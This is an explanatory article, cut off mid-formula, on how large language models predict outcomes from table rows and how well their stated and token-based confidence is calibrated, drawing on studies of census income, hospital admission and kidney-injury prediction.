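# Confident errors of large language models on tables from unfamiliar domains

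## How a language model predicts a row of a table, and what its confidence means

A large language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, including a good deal about which patients die, which people earn well and which borrowers default. A user can therefore write out one row of a table as text, ask for an outcome missing from the row, and get a prediction. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction when the prompt contains no labelled rows (rows with the outcome filled in) and few-shot prediction when it contains a few.

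The model also returns a prediction, often with high confidence, when its training text contains little or nothing useful about the table's field. A user without labels has nothing to check these predictions against, so the wrong ones are hard to spot.

People accept that risk because labels are expensive. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, point out that pretrained models appeal to users in many fields because they avoid the cost of collecting labels. *Marginal Response Surface Elicitation for Zero-Label Tabular Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the user has only unlabelled records, the meaning of the columns and the name of the target. Some methods for this case ask the language model for each prediction. Others use it to produce rules, decision trees or pseudo-labels (labels that stand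 in for true ones) and build a simpler model from those.

Language models are usually compared with a supervised baseline, an ordinary tabular model trained on labelled rows of the same table. Common choices are logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each column, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Such a baseline often needs few labelled rows to match a language model. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested seven language models on ten public tables. With no labelled rows in the prompt, the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored 62.5 out of 100 on macro-F1 (an accuracy-like score that gives every class equal weight), while the best baseline scored 80.0 with all the training rows. With about 64 or more labelled rows, trained methods matched or beat every language model that had the same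 rows in its prompt.

### From row to risk score

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) invented a patient in *MedJev* to illustrate their test of an open medical model. He is 67 and arrives at an emergency department by ambulance, short of breath. His heart rate is 118, his oxygen saturation 91% and his blood pressure 96 over 58. He came three times in the past year, and two of those visits ended in admission. The question is whether this visit will too.

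The patient is one row in the hospital's database. Turning that row into text is called serialisation, and there are many ways to do it. Lee and colleagues used JSON, a notation of named fields, so one line of the prompt was "heart_rate_bpm": 118. *TabLLM* (2022), an early method for classifying table rows with a language model, used short sentences such as "The age is 42". The column names matter as much as the values because they link 118 to whatever the training text contains about fast heartbeats.

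The format of a row affects some of a model's decisions. Zhang and colleagues took rows written as bare arrays of values and rewrote each one as a list, as sentences, as JSON and as a small Markdown table. Each format kept all the information, yet each changed between 12% and 21% of every model's decisions. The overall scores changed much less, because the changed decisions were mostly on borderline rows.

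A prompt surrounds the serialised row. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) builds its prompt from a sentence naming the population, a bulleted list of the person's attributes, and a question with two lettered answers. The sentence about the population is easy to leave out, but it should be included because the same man may have a 70% chance of admission at one hospital and a 40% chance at another, and a single score cannot be right for both.

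The user wants a risk score, a probability between 0 and 1 that the outcome is positive (here, that the hospital admits the patient). There are three common ways to get such a score from a language model, though one of them yields something slightly different.

### Three readings of confidence

**Token probabilities.** The prompt ends with "A: Yes. B: No. Answer:", and the user reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. Suppose they are 0.60 and 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. Cruz and colleagues compute the score as

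$$r = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.20} = 0.75.$$

Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, some researchers ask again with the answers swapped and average the two scores. This is still worth doing, because reversing the answer options changed 23% of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' row classifications in tests by Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI sells this version of GPT-6 Luna for such fixed-choice questions. A model can also spell the same answer in several ways. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) had models answer HIGH or LOW for each patient, and added up the probabilities of "HIGH", "High" and "high", with and without a leading space, before normalising.

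Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities. GPT-6 Luna returned none, so Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers at random from the model and instead used the share that agreed with its original decision. Even when probabilities are available, written reasoning can make them misleading. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which a model that reads images as well as text reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation. After a single round, the probability of the answer tokens rose nearly to 1. A token probability measured after reasoning mostly reflects how well the answer fits that reasoning, so it is a poor guide to whether the patient will go home.

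A user can ask the model to write a probability as a number. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked "How likely is it for the patient to have" a given disease and took the percentage in the reply. *VRLLM* (2026), a study of a company's private transaction data, asked for a score between 1 and 1000. This method works with any model that writes text, but Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, found that written probabilities separated positive from negative cases less well than token probabilities did in six open models of that time.

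**Stated confidence in the chosen answer** is a number the model writes after committing to an answer. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) required a yes-or-no prediction of kidney injury and a confidence from 0 to 1. This number is how sure the model is that its answer is correct, not how likely it thinks the outcome is. For example, "admitted, 0.9" and "not admitted, 0.9" are equally confident, but the matching risk scores for admission are 0.9 and 0.1. A risk score $p$ implies a confidence of $\max(p, 1-p)$ in the more likely answer.

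### Calibration and ranking

A risk score is calibrated if it agrees with frequencies: of all the rows that score 0.8, 80% turn out positive. In symbols, with $f(X)$ the score and $Y = 1$ a positive outcome,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = r) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ that occurs.}$$

Calibration is defined the same way for confidence in an answer, with "the answer is correct" in place of "the outcome is positive". Both definitions apply to groups of rows, so a single prediction cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated.

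The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

If five of ten predictions made at confidence 0.9 are correct, their accuracy is 0.5 and the ECE is 0.4. If ten more are made at confidence 0.6 and six are correct, the second bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.2. For risk scores, the calculation compares the average score in each bin with the share of positive rows. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that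 researchers rarely justify this choice.

The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) measures only how well the scores rank the rows. It is the chance that a random positive row scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two positive rows score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative rows score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive row scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.8), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and an AUC below 0.5 means that positive rows tend to score lower than negative ones. Halving every score would not change the AUC, because the order of the rows would stay the same.

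Failure-prediction AUC applies the same idea to errors. It is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. If scores above 0.5 count as positive, the model is wrong on two of the same five rows, the positive row at 0.4 (confidence 0.6) and the negative row at 0.8 (confidence 0.8). The three correct predictions have confidences 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The correct prediction has higher confidence in four of the six pairs and equal confidence in one, which gives 4.5/6, or 0.75. A user who wants to send doubtful rows to a human needs this figure to be high. On the public tables of Zhang and colleagues, it was 0.74 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 0.55 for the older Llama-3.3-70B, which is barely better than picking the doubtful rows at random.

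An answer's token probability is also sensitive to the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models' answers to general-knowledge questions and kept each answer fixed while changing only the preceding text. The token probability's failure-prediction AUC averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702 throughout, so the prompt determined which of the two measures looked better. The test did not involve tables, but the mechanism is not specific to general-knowledge questions.

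Good ranking with bad calibration is common. Lee and colleagues asked MedJev for the probability that a patient would die in hospital, reading it from the answer-letter tokens. The AUC was 0.926, about level with XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 labelled admissions (0.902). But the average score was 0.312, and only 2.6% of the patients died. The difference between those two numbers is 0.286, which is also the ECE. They can only coincide if the scores were too high practically everywhere on the scale. An error that uniform is cheap to repair. Lee and colleagues fitted two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on labelled rows and replaced each score $p$ by

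$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

a method known as Platt scaling. For positive $a$ this keeps the rows in order, so the AUC stayed at 0.926 while the ECE fell to 0.007. Fifty labelled rows were enough to bring it down to about 0.03.

The opposite failure, good calibration with no ability to rank rows, is worse, though it can produce a better calibration score. Cruz and colleagues note that if 30% of rows are positive, a model that gives every row a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them. Gao and colleagues found nearly this when they asked two models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B (both now old), whether each of 660 hospital patients had sepsis. The token scores all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, and their average AUC across the diseases in the study was 0.499. Yet the ECE for sepsis was 0.07, slightly better than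 the 0.09 of XGBoost, which did find signal in the same records. The ECE was low because 43% of these patients had sepsis, not far from the models' scores of about 33%. For heart failure, which 11% had, the same near-constant score produced an ECE of 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other. A low ECE reported without AUC therefore doesn't show that a model can tell positive rows from negative ones.

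### Uncertain outcomes and missing knowledge

Suppose 1,000 patients have exactly the same row as the 67-year-old, and the hospital admits 700 of them. A model that sees only these columns can do no better than give each patient a score of 0.7. The remaining uncertainty is in the outcome itself, and statisticians call it aleatoric. Uncertainty from not knowing how the columns relate to the outcome is epistemic, and more data can reduce it.

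*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates outcome uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of training data improves on 50%. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could beat 50%, so the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model of analysis. For tables, the columns determine where that line falls. Outcome uncertainty is whatever would remain after unlimited labelled rows with these columns, and adding a column for the number of free beds makes some of it learnable.

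A risk score mixes uncertainty about the outcome with the model's lack of knowledge. A score of 0.5 may mean that half of such patients are admitted to hospital, or that the model has nothing to go on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that standard calibration measures treat both cases alike, although one calls for abstaining and the other for finding more information. A supervised baseline can help distinguish them. Ren and colleagues divide the language model's AUC by that of XGBoost, which they use as a rough estimate of how well the columns can predict the outcome. If XGBoost reaches 0.85 and the language model 0.55, the columns contain signal that the language model misses. If both score 0.5, there is probably little signal to find, though a baseline trained on few labelled rows can miss it too.

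Models that lack the relevant knowledge don't reliably change their answers when a table is rewritten, either. Zhang and colleagues also tested "decision models", language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. On row classification and on spotting anomalous rows, 17–23% of decisions were wrong and stayed the same under every rewrite of the table. The models' average confidence in these decisions was 0.67–0.86, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.76–0.90 for correct decisions that also never changed.

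### Three kinds of unfamiliar table

A table can be unfamiliar because it has no signal, because its signal is absent from the training text, or because its signal contradicts what that text suggests. The last column below shows what a well-behaved model would do.

| Kind of table | Supervised baseline's AUC | Language model's AUC | Scores a well-behaved model should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | The base rate (the overall share of positive rows) for every row |
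| Signal absent from the text | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 | Close to the base rate, until labelled rows teach it more |
| Signal against the text | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Moderate scores, and a reversal once labelled rows contradict them |

If someone fills in a table's outcome column by tossing a coin, the other columns don't help predict the outcome, so strong confidence in any prediction is a mistake. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, gave strongly confident predictions on a table with random labels.

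Private data usually contains signal that is absent from the model's training text, such as a company's internal product codes or the habits of one hospital. The MedJev results suggest this. The model kept up with XGBoost on predicting deaths, which medical writing covers at length, but on predicting admission two hours after arrival it reached an AUC of 0.742 against XGBoost's 0.824. Lee and colleagues attribute gaps like this to local hospital operations. An AUC of 0.742 is still far above chance, so in most real tables, part of the signal is probably in the training text and part is specific to the organization.

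A zero-shot prompt usually doesn't state the base rate, so the model has to estimate it. The estimate can be far off, as the average score of 0.312 for deaths shows. A model with no other useful information should return roughly the base rate for every row if the prompt states it. Otherwise, its scores should at least stay close together and away from 0 and 1.

The hardest case is signal that contradicts the text. Imagine a clinic that invites healthy older people for routine checks but sees younger people only when another doctor has found something wrong. In its records, youth goes with disease. A language model that follows the general medical literature will rank these patients backwards, and nothing in any single row gives the reversal away. (An AUC below 0.5 doesn't prove that a table is of this kind. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 0.421 in the MedJev tests on whether a patient would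 stay longer than seven days, while a larger model of the same family scored 0.664 on the same patients.)

A rule such as "older patients are sicker" may hold in most clinics, and a model that relies on it can be well calibrated across many tables while getting most rows of one table wrong. Expecting the model to predict the base rate for that table would be too strict, because the rule looks like a good reason to depart from it. It is reasonable to expect the model's scores to be no more extreme than the rule's accuracy across tables justifies, and to change when the model is given a few dozen labelled rows that contradict the rule.

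## Income from census records: overconfidence on a subject the model knows

The training text of a language model contains a lot about who earns what in the United States, so a model can rank Americans by income fairly well without any labelled rows. Its scores can still be far too confident. Income is a useful comparison for unfamiliar tables because, if a model is overconfident even on a subject it knows, its overconfidence elsewhere can't be taken as a sign of ignorance.

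Most of the evidence comes from 2024, when Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on the American Community Survey, a US census survey with records of about 3.2 million people. They set five yes-or-no tasks. The main one asked whether an employed person earns more than $50,000 a year, given ten columns such as occupation, schooling, age and weekly working hours. The others asked whether a person has a job, has public health insurance, commutes for more than 20 minutes, or moved house in the past year. The models had between 2 and 141 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and all are now old.

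The income test used 160,000 people, of whom 37% earned more than $50,000. Two supervised baselines learned from another 1.5 million. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.90 with an ECE that rounds to zero, and logistic regression reached 0.79 with an ECE of 0.03. Every language model with at least 8 billion parameters ranked people better than logistic regression did, even though the language models had no labelled rows. But their ECEs, with lettered answers, ranged from 0.16 to 0.32. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.24, and its accuracy of 0.74 only matched logistic regression's.

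The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 7B had an AUC of 0.84 but an accuracy of only 0.37, well below a coin toss. It scored practically everyone above 0.5, so it was right only about the 37% whose income was above the threshold. Its scores still ranked people in roughly the right order, which is why the AUC was high. The ECE was 0.61, close to the 0.63 that a score of exactly 1 for everybody would have given. A user with some labelled rows could correct many of these errors by raising the cut-off, but a user without them would see only confident predictions that practically everyone is well paid.

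Moving the cut-off or rescaling all the scores doesn't fix every error. Cruz and colleagues found that the tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. For the tuned Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. Platt scaling adjusts every score with the same formula, so people with the same true chance would still get different scores.

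### What instruction tuning does to the scores

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second, instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer questions and follow requests, often with the help of human ratings. Cruz and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models to see how the second stage changed risk scores. They measured each model's bias, which is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so positive values mean overconfidence.

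Tuning moved Llama 3 70B's bias from −0.07 to +0.22. The AUC stayed at 0.86 and accuracy hardly changed (0.70 before, 0.69 after). Average confidence must therefore have risen from about 0.63 to about 0.91, although the model was no better at telling high earners from low ones. The other pairs mostly followed the same pattern. Base models gave nearly everyone a score around 0.5, which is too cautious when the columns predict income so well, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1.

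Scores near 0 and 1 can be justified. XGBoost's scores were well calibrated and also widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. That figure follows from its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome (lower is better). For calibrated scores, the variance equals the base rate times its complement, minus the Brier score. Here that is 0.37 × 0.63 − 0.13, or about 0.10, and the standard deviation is its square root.

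Cruz and colleagues tested whether the spread of scores shrinks when the columns contain less information. They gave Mixtral 8x7B only two columns, place of birth and race, and then added two more at a time. Birthplace and race are weak predictors of income, so a calibrated model would start with scores close to 37% for everyone and spread them out as columns were added. Both the base and tuned versions of Mixtral were less confident with fewer columns. But the standard deviation of the base model's scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, much too narrow for the full set of columns, while the tuned model's was between 0.16 and 0.41. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes scores towards the extremes regardless of how uncertain the outcome is. The experiment covers only one pair of models, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

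The same effect has since appeared in studies that used exam-style questions instead of census tables. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base and tuned models from five providers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Many tuned models put almost all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception. Among models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out and were calibrated about as well as base models, or better.

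Tuned models usually run inside a chat format that marks the user's turn and the model's, so the effect of tuning has to be separated from the effect of the format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models with and without the chat format. Tuning alone raised the ECE by 0.131 on average and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The chat format added only another 0.027 to the ECE. To explain the effect of tuning, they cite earlier work on reward models, which grade a model's answers during tuning. Those reward models tended to favour confident answers whether or not they were correct.

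Tuning also raises stated confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.2% of a set of school science questions correctly both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The tuned model's confidence was closer to its accuracy, because the base model had been badly underconfident. On harder questions, tuning brought accuracy to 68.4%, while the tuned model's stated confidence was 91.8%.

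### Asking for a number instead of a letter

Cruz and colleagues also tried asking for the probability that a person earns more than $50,000, and had the model complete a number that began with "0.". On income, this cut GPT-4o mini's ECE from 0.24 to 0.05 and raised its accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78. The AUC slipped from 0.85 to 0.83, probably because models write only a few different numbers, so many people tie. Most tuned models improved in the same way on most tasks, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini's results on all five tasks were:

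| Task | XGBoost AUC | AUC, lettered answers | AUC, written number | ECE, lettered answers | ECE, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Has a job | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Public health insurance | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Moved house in the past year | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

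The low ECE of 0.05 on income would have been a poor predictor of calibration on the other tasks. Each task had at least one language model whose written probabilities were well calibrated, but the model differed between tasks, and a user needs labelled data to identify it. Cruz and colleagues conclude that some labelled test data may always be necessary.

Of the tasks in the census study, predicting who moved house is the closest to an unfamiliar subject. The people in this task were aged 18 to 35, and the columns included their marital status, work and income. The best language model reached an AUC of 0.58, below logistic regression at 0.61 and XGBoost at 0.74. XGBoost's result shows that the columns contain a usable signal, but general writing about young adults presumably contains little information about which of them moved in a particular year.

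GPT-4o mini was no less confident about whether people had moved house than about their income. Its accuracy on lettered answers about moving was 0.73, the same as the share of people with the more common outcome, so it must have given that answer for practically everyone. An ECE of 0.26 then implies an average confidence of about 0.99. On income, an accuracy of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.24 imply about 0.98, assuming that it was overconfident across the whole scale. These confidence levels are too similar to show that the model ranks people well by income and hardly at all by whether they moved. The tuned Gemma 2B did even worse on moving house, where it chose the less common outcome for almost everyone and had an ECE of 0.73.

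Asking a model to write its confidence as a number doesn't always improve calibration, either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.11 for the tuned Llama 3.1 70B when they read its token probabilities in the chat format, and 0.41 when they asked it for a percentage. The wording of the question may explain why this result differs from the census one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model four possible answers, only one of them correct, and asked about each in turn how likely it was to be correct. Cruz and colleagues asked about the person's income without proposing an answer. Models seem to favor answers that appear to be their own. Across the six models, written confidence was 18 percentage points higher when an answer appeared in the model's turn of the conversation than when the same answer appeared in the user's.

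### Dividing by the probability of the allowed answers

A score from lettered answers also depends on a piece of arithmetic that is easy to overlook. The formula $P(A)/(P(A)+P(B))$ throws away the probability of every other token. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.004 and "B" a probability of 0.001. The score is

$$\frac{0.004}{0.004 + 0.001} = 0.8,$$

the same as if the two probabilities had been 0.76 and 0.19. In the first case, 99.5% of the probability was on something else. If that was mostly ways to begin a sentence, such as "Based on", then 0.8 may still be a fair summary of where the sentence was heading. If it was the start of "It is impossible to say", a score of 0.8 is badly misleading.

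Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call this distortion renormalisation bias. They are mainly concerned with synonyms. If a model has to label a comment as joy or sadness and its most probable word is "thrilling", that word counts for nothing in the usual calculation. They propose sharing out the probability of the 50 most likely tokens among the labels according to similarity of meaning:

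$$P(l) = \frac{\sum_v P(v)\,w(v,l)}{\sum_{l'}\sum_v P(v)\,w(v,l')}, \qquad w(v,l) = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{sim}(v,l) - 0.8\bigr).$$

Here $v$ is a token, $l$ is a label, and sim measures how closely the model's internal vectors for the two align. On a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, the method reduced the ECE of the small model Qwen-3-1.7B from 0.574 to 0.069. On comments whose toxicity human raters disagreed about, the ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.108. The AUC rose in both tests, so the method did more than make every score less extreme.

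These results come from text classification with two small models, and the method may not help much with the census prompts. The new formula still divides by the total for the allowed labels. The letter "A" has no synonyms that mean "below $50,000", so with 0.004 on "A", 0.001 on "B" and no similar tokens among the other 48, the formula again gives 0.8. The method can find more similar tokens when the labels are words, such as "high" and "low".

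Renormalisation can't fully explain the overconfidence in the census study, because Cruz and colleagues applied the same formula to base models, whose scores mostly came out too cautious. Renormalisation is also still common practice. *Calibration without Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on calibrating models without labels, also divides by the total for the valid answers, and Müller and colleagues adopted the step after checking it on their own questions.

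An easy precaution is to record $P(A)+P(B)$ next to the score. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) records the equivalent total for models that rate emotions in videos from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, set to think as little as possible, often put a substantial share of its probability on tokens that weren't ratings. If the total is 0.005, the score is based on only 0.5% of the model's probability, though even a total near 1 doesn't make the score correct.

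### Newer models

Several recent studies have measured the confidence of newer models. None tested the models on tables, so the studies can show whether confidence has improved in general but not whether the census results would now be different.

The most similar test is LifeEval, from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026). Given a person's sex and an age they reached, a model guesses their age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. The best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, so a well-calibrated model has to express a lot of uncertainty. Five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, had an average ECE of 0.037. Six chat models averaged 0.150, although their guesses were almost as good. So some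 models can express uncertainty about an outcome accurately, at least when the relevant statistics are public and the question makes the uncertainty obvious. But on the hardest questions, which required a guess within one year, the 11 models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) found a trade-off in text classification like the one in the census study. They averaged results over nine open models and five datasets. When the models stated their confidence on a five-point verbal scale after answering, the ECE was 0.150 and the failure-prediction AUC was 0.636. Token probabilities for the full labels gave a worse ECE, 0.223, but a much better AUC, 0.764. Replacing the labels with single letters, as the census prompts do, lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points.

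Recalibration can make stated confidence look better than it is. In a test from *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged how formal a text was. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.316 to 0.060. The recalibrated confidence was right on average but almost useless for finding errors. Its Brier score was 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would have scored.

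*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, with three runs per model. With four options, guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

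A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models typically fell back on 25% and were, if anything, underconfident. That is encouraging, but a question about a kiosk is obviously unanswerable, while a row of a table usually gives no sign that the answer is out of reach. Age, income and marital status look just as useful for predicting who moved house as for predicting who has a job.

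Models from the second half of 2026 are still overconfident in some settings. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained made-up claims, and found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.18 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.16 for GPT-6 Sol. Among the decision models in that study, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%. If tables behave similarly, as GPT-4o mini's five census results suggest, a model's good calibration on one table is weak evidence that it will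 be well calibrated on the next.

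## Kidney injury in hospital records: the same confidence whether right or wrong

The overconfident models in the census study still tended to score high earners above low earners. Dasula and colleagues found a worse problem in hospital records, where their language model stated practically the same confidence for every patient. Its stated confidence therefore couldn't be used to tell which predictions were wrong.

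The task was to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up as a rise in blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. Dasula and colleagues selected 10,000 admissions, half of them with kidney injury, and trained XGBoost on 8,000. For 300 of the remaining patients, they wrote out 50 columns as text and gave the text to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2024. For each patient, the model had to give a yes-or-no prediction, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the five features that mattered most.

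They tried four prompts. The simplest contained only the patient's row. The second added the five features that most influenced XGBoost's prediction for that patient, with the size and direction of each effect. The third instead added four labelled patients, two with kidney injury and two without. The fourth added both the XGBoost information and the labelled patients.

| Prompt | Predicted injuries (of 300) | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
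|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row only | 0 | 49.0% | 0.856 | 0.366 |
| Row and XGBoost's evidence | 13 | 52.0% | 0.856 | 0.336 |
| Row and four examples | 82 | 68.3% | 0.937 | 0.254 |
| Row, evidence and examples | 113 | 75.3% | 0.939 | 0.202 |

The counts of predicted injuries can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores that Dasula and colleagues published. F1 combines the share of injured patients that a model finds with the share of its injury predictions that are correct. When given only a patient's row of the table, the model answered "no injury" for everyone, so its F1 was 0 and it was correct only for the 49% of patients who had no injury. XGBoost was correct for 82.3% of patients.

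With the same confidence for every patient, the ECE is simply the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = |0.856 - 0.490| = 0.366.$$

The same subtraction gives the ECE for the next two prompts. For the last prompt it gives 0.186, but the ECE was 0.202. An ECE can exceed the overall gap only if the model is underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others, so the confidence did vary a little under that prompt. It was still nearly useless for finding errors, with a failure-prediction AUC of 0.50 with only the row and 0.533 with the four examples.

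Some of the ECE for the simplest prompt results from how Dasula and colleagues chose the patients. Answering "no injury" with confidence 0.856 means a predicted risk of 0.144. Far fewer than half of ordinary hospital patients develop acute kidney injury, so 0.144 might have been a sensible average in an unselected group.

### Missing uncertainty or bad reporting

Dasula and colleagues conclude that the model has no awareness of what it doesn't know. Their experiment can't show this, because they looked only at the confidence number the model wrote and not at its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two measures on the same questions for several models. Stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than confidence based on token probabilities. In the worst cases, the model spread its token probability over many answers but still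 wrote a high number. Qwen's token probabilities may likewise have contained some useful uncertainty about the kidney patients that its written number didn't reflect.

The model may also have had no internal signal that it was wrong. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a medical model on images of bowel tissue, and the model stated the same confidence 96% of the time. Its token probabilities seemed to identify errors better, but much of that advantage came from images where some tissue types were missing from the model's 20 most likely tokens. On images where all nine types were among those tokens, token probabilities did worse than chance.

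Written reasoning also distorts token probabilities on hospital records. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b which of 3,228 hospital patients would die. When the model answered directly, its confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1. When it reasoned first, its lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended in a verdict before the model answered, for example that the patient was likely to die.

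### What the four examples changed

Adding four labelled patients as examples raised Qwen's accuracy by 19 percentage points. Dasula and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples activated medical knowledge the model already had. But examples can also raise accuracy just by changing how often a model gives each answer.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, using hospital discharge summaries instead of tables. Qwen3-8B predicted which cancer patients would die within 90 days. Without examples, it predicted death for 36% of them, although only 16% died. Five labelled examples brought this down to 18% and raised accuracy from 75% to 83%. Yet the average AUC fell from 0.858 to 0.818 with similar patients as examples, and to 0.809 with random ones. Moving the cut-off on the original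 scores, without adding examples, raised accuracy to 86.5%. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 83.6% accurate.

Examples can also push predictions the other way. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model from early 2026, to estimate the risk of death for 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain. With a cut-off of 0.5, adding examples to the prompt, all of patients who had died, raised the share of patients predicted to die from about 54% to 69% and lowered accuracy from 64% to 50%. The AUC changed little, from 0.874 to 0.861.

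The kidney result probably includes some of this effect, since two of the four example patients had kidney injury and the number of predicted injuries rose from 0 to 82. Of those predictions, 70 were right, so with examples the model could pick out some injured patients. It might also have been able to rank patients by risk without examples. The AUCs that Dasula and colleagues report for Qwen don't show whether it could, because they match what the yes-or-no answers alone would give.

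### Comparing the reasons

Dasula and colleagues also checked whether the two models relied on the same features. For XGBoost, they used SHAP, which replaces features with typical values in many combinations and measures how much the prediction changes. This gives each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. For Qwen, they used the five features it listed.

They compared the two top-five lists with an attribution disagreement score:

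$$\text{score} = 1 - \tau.$$

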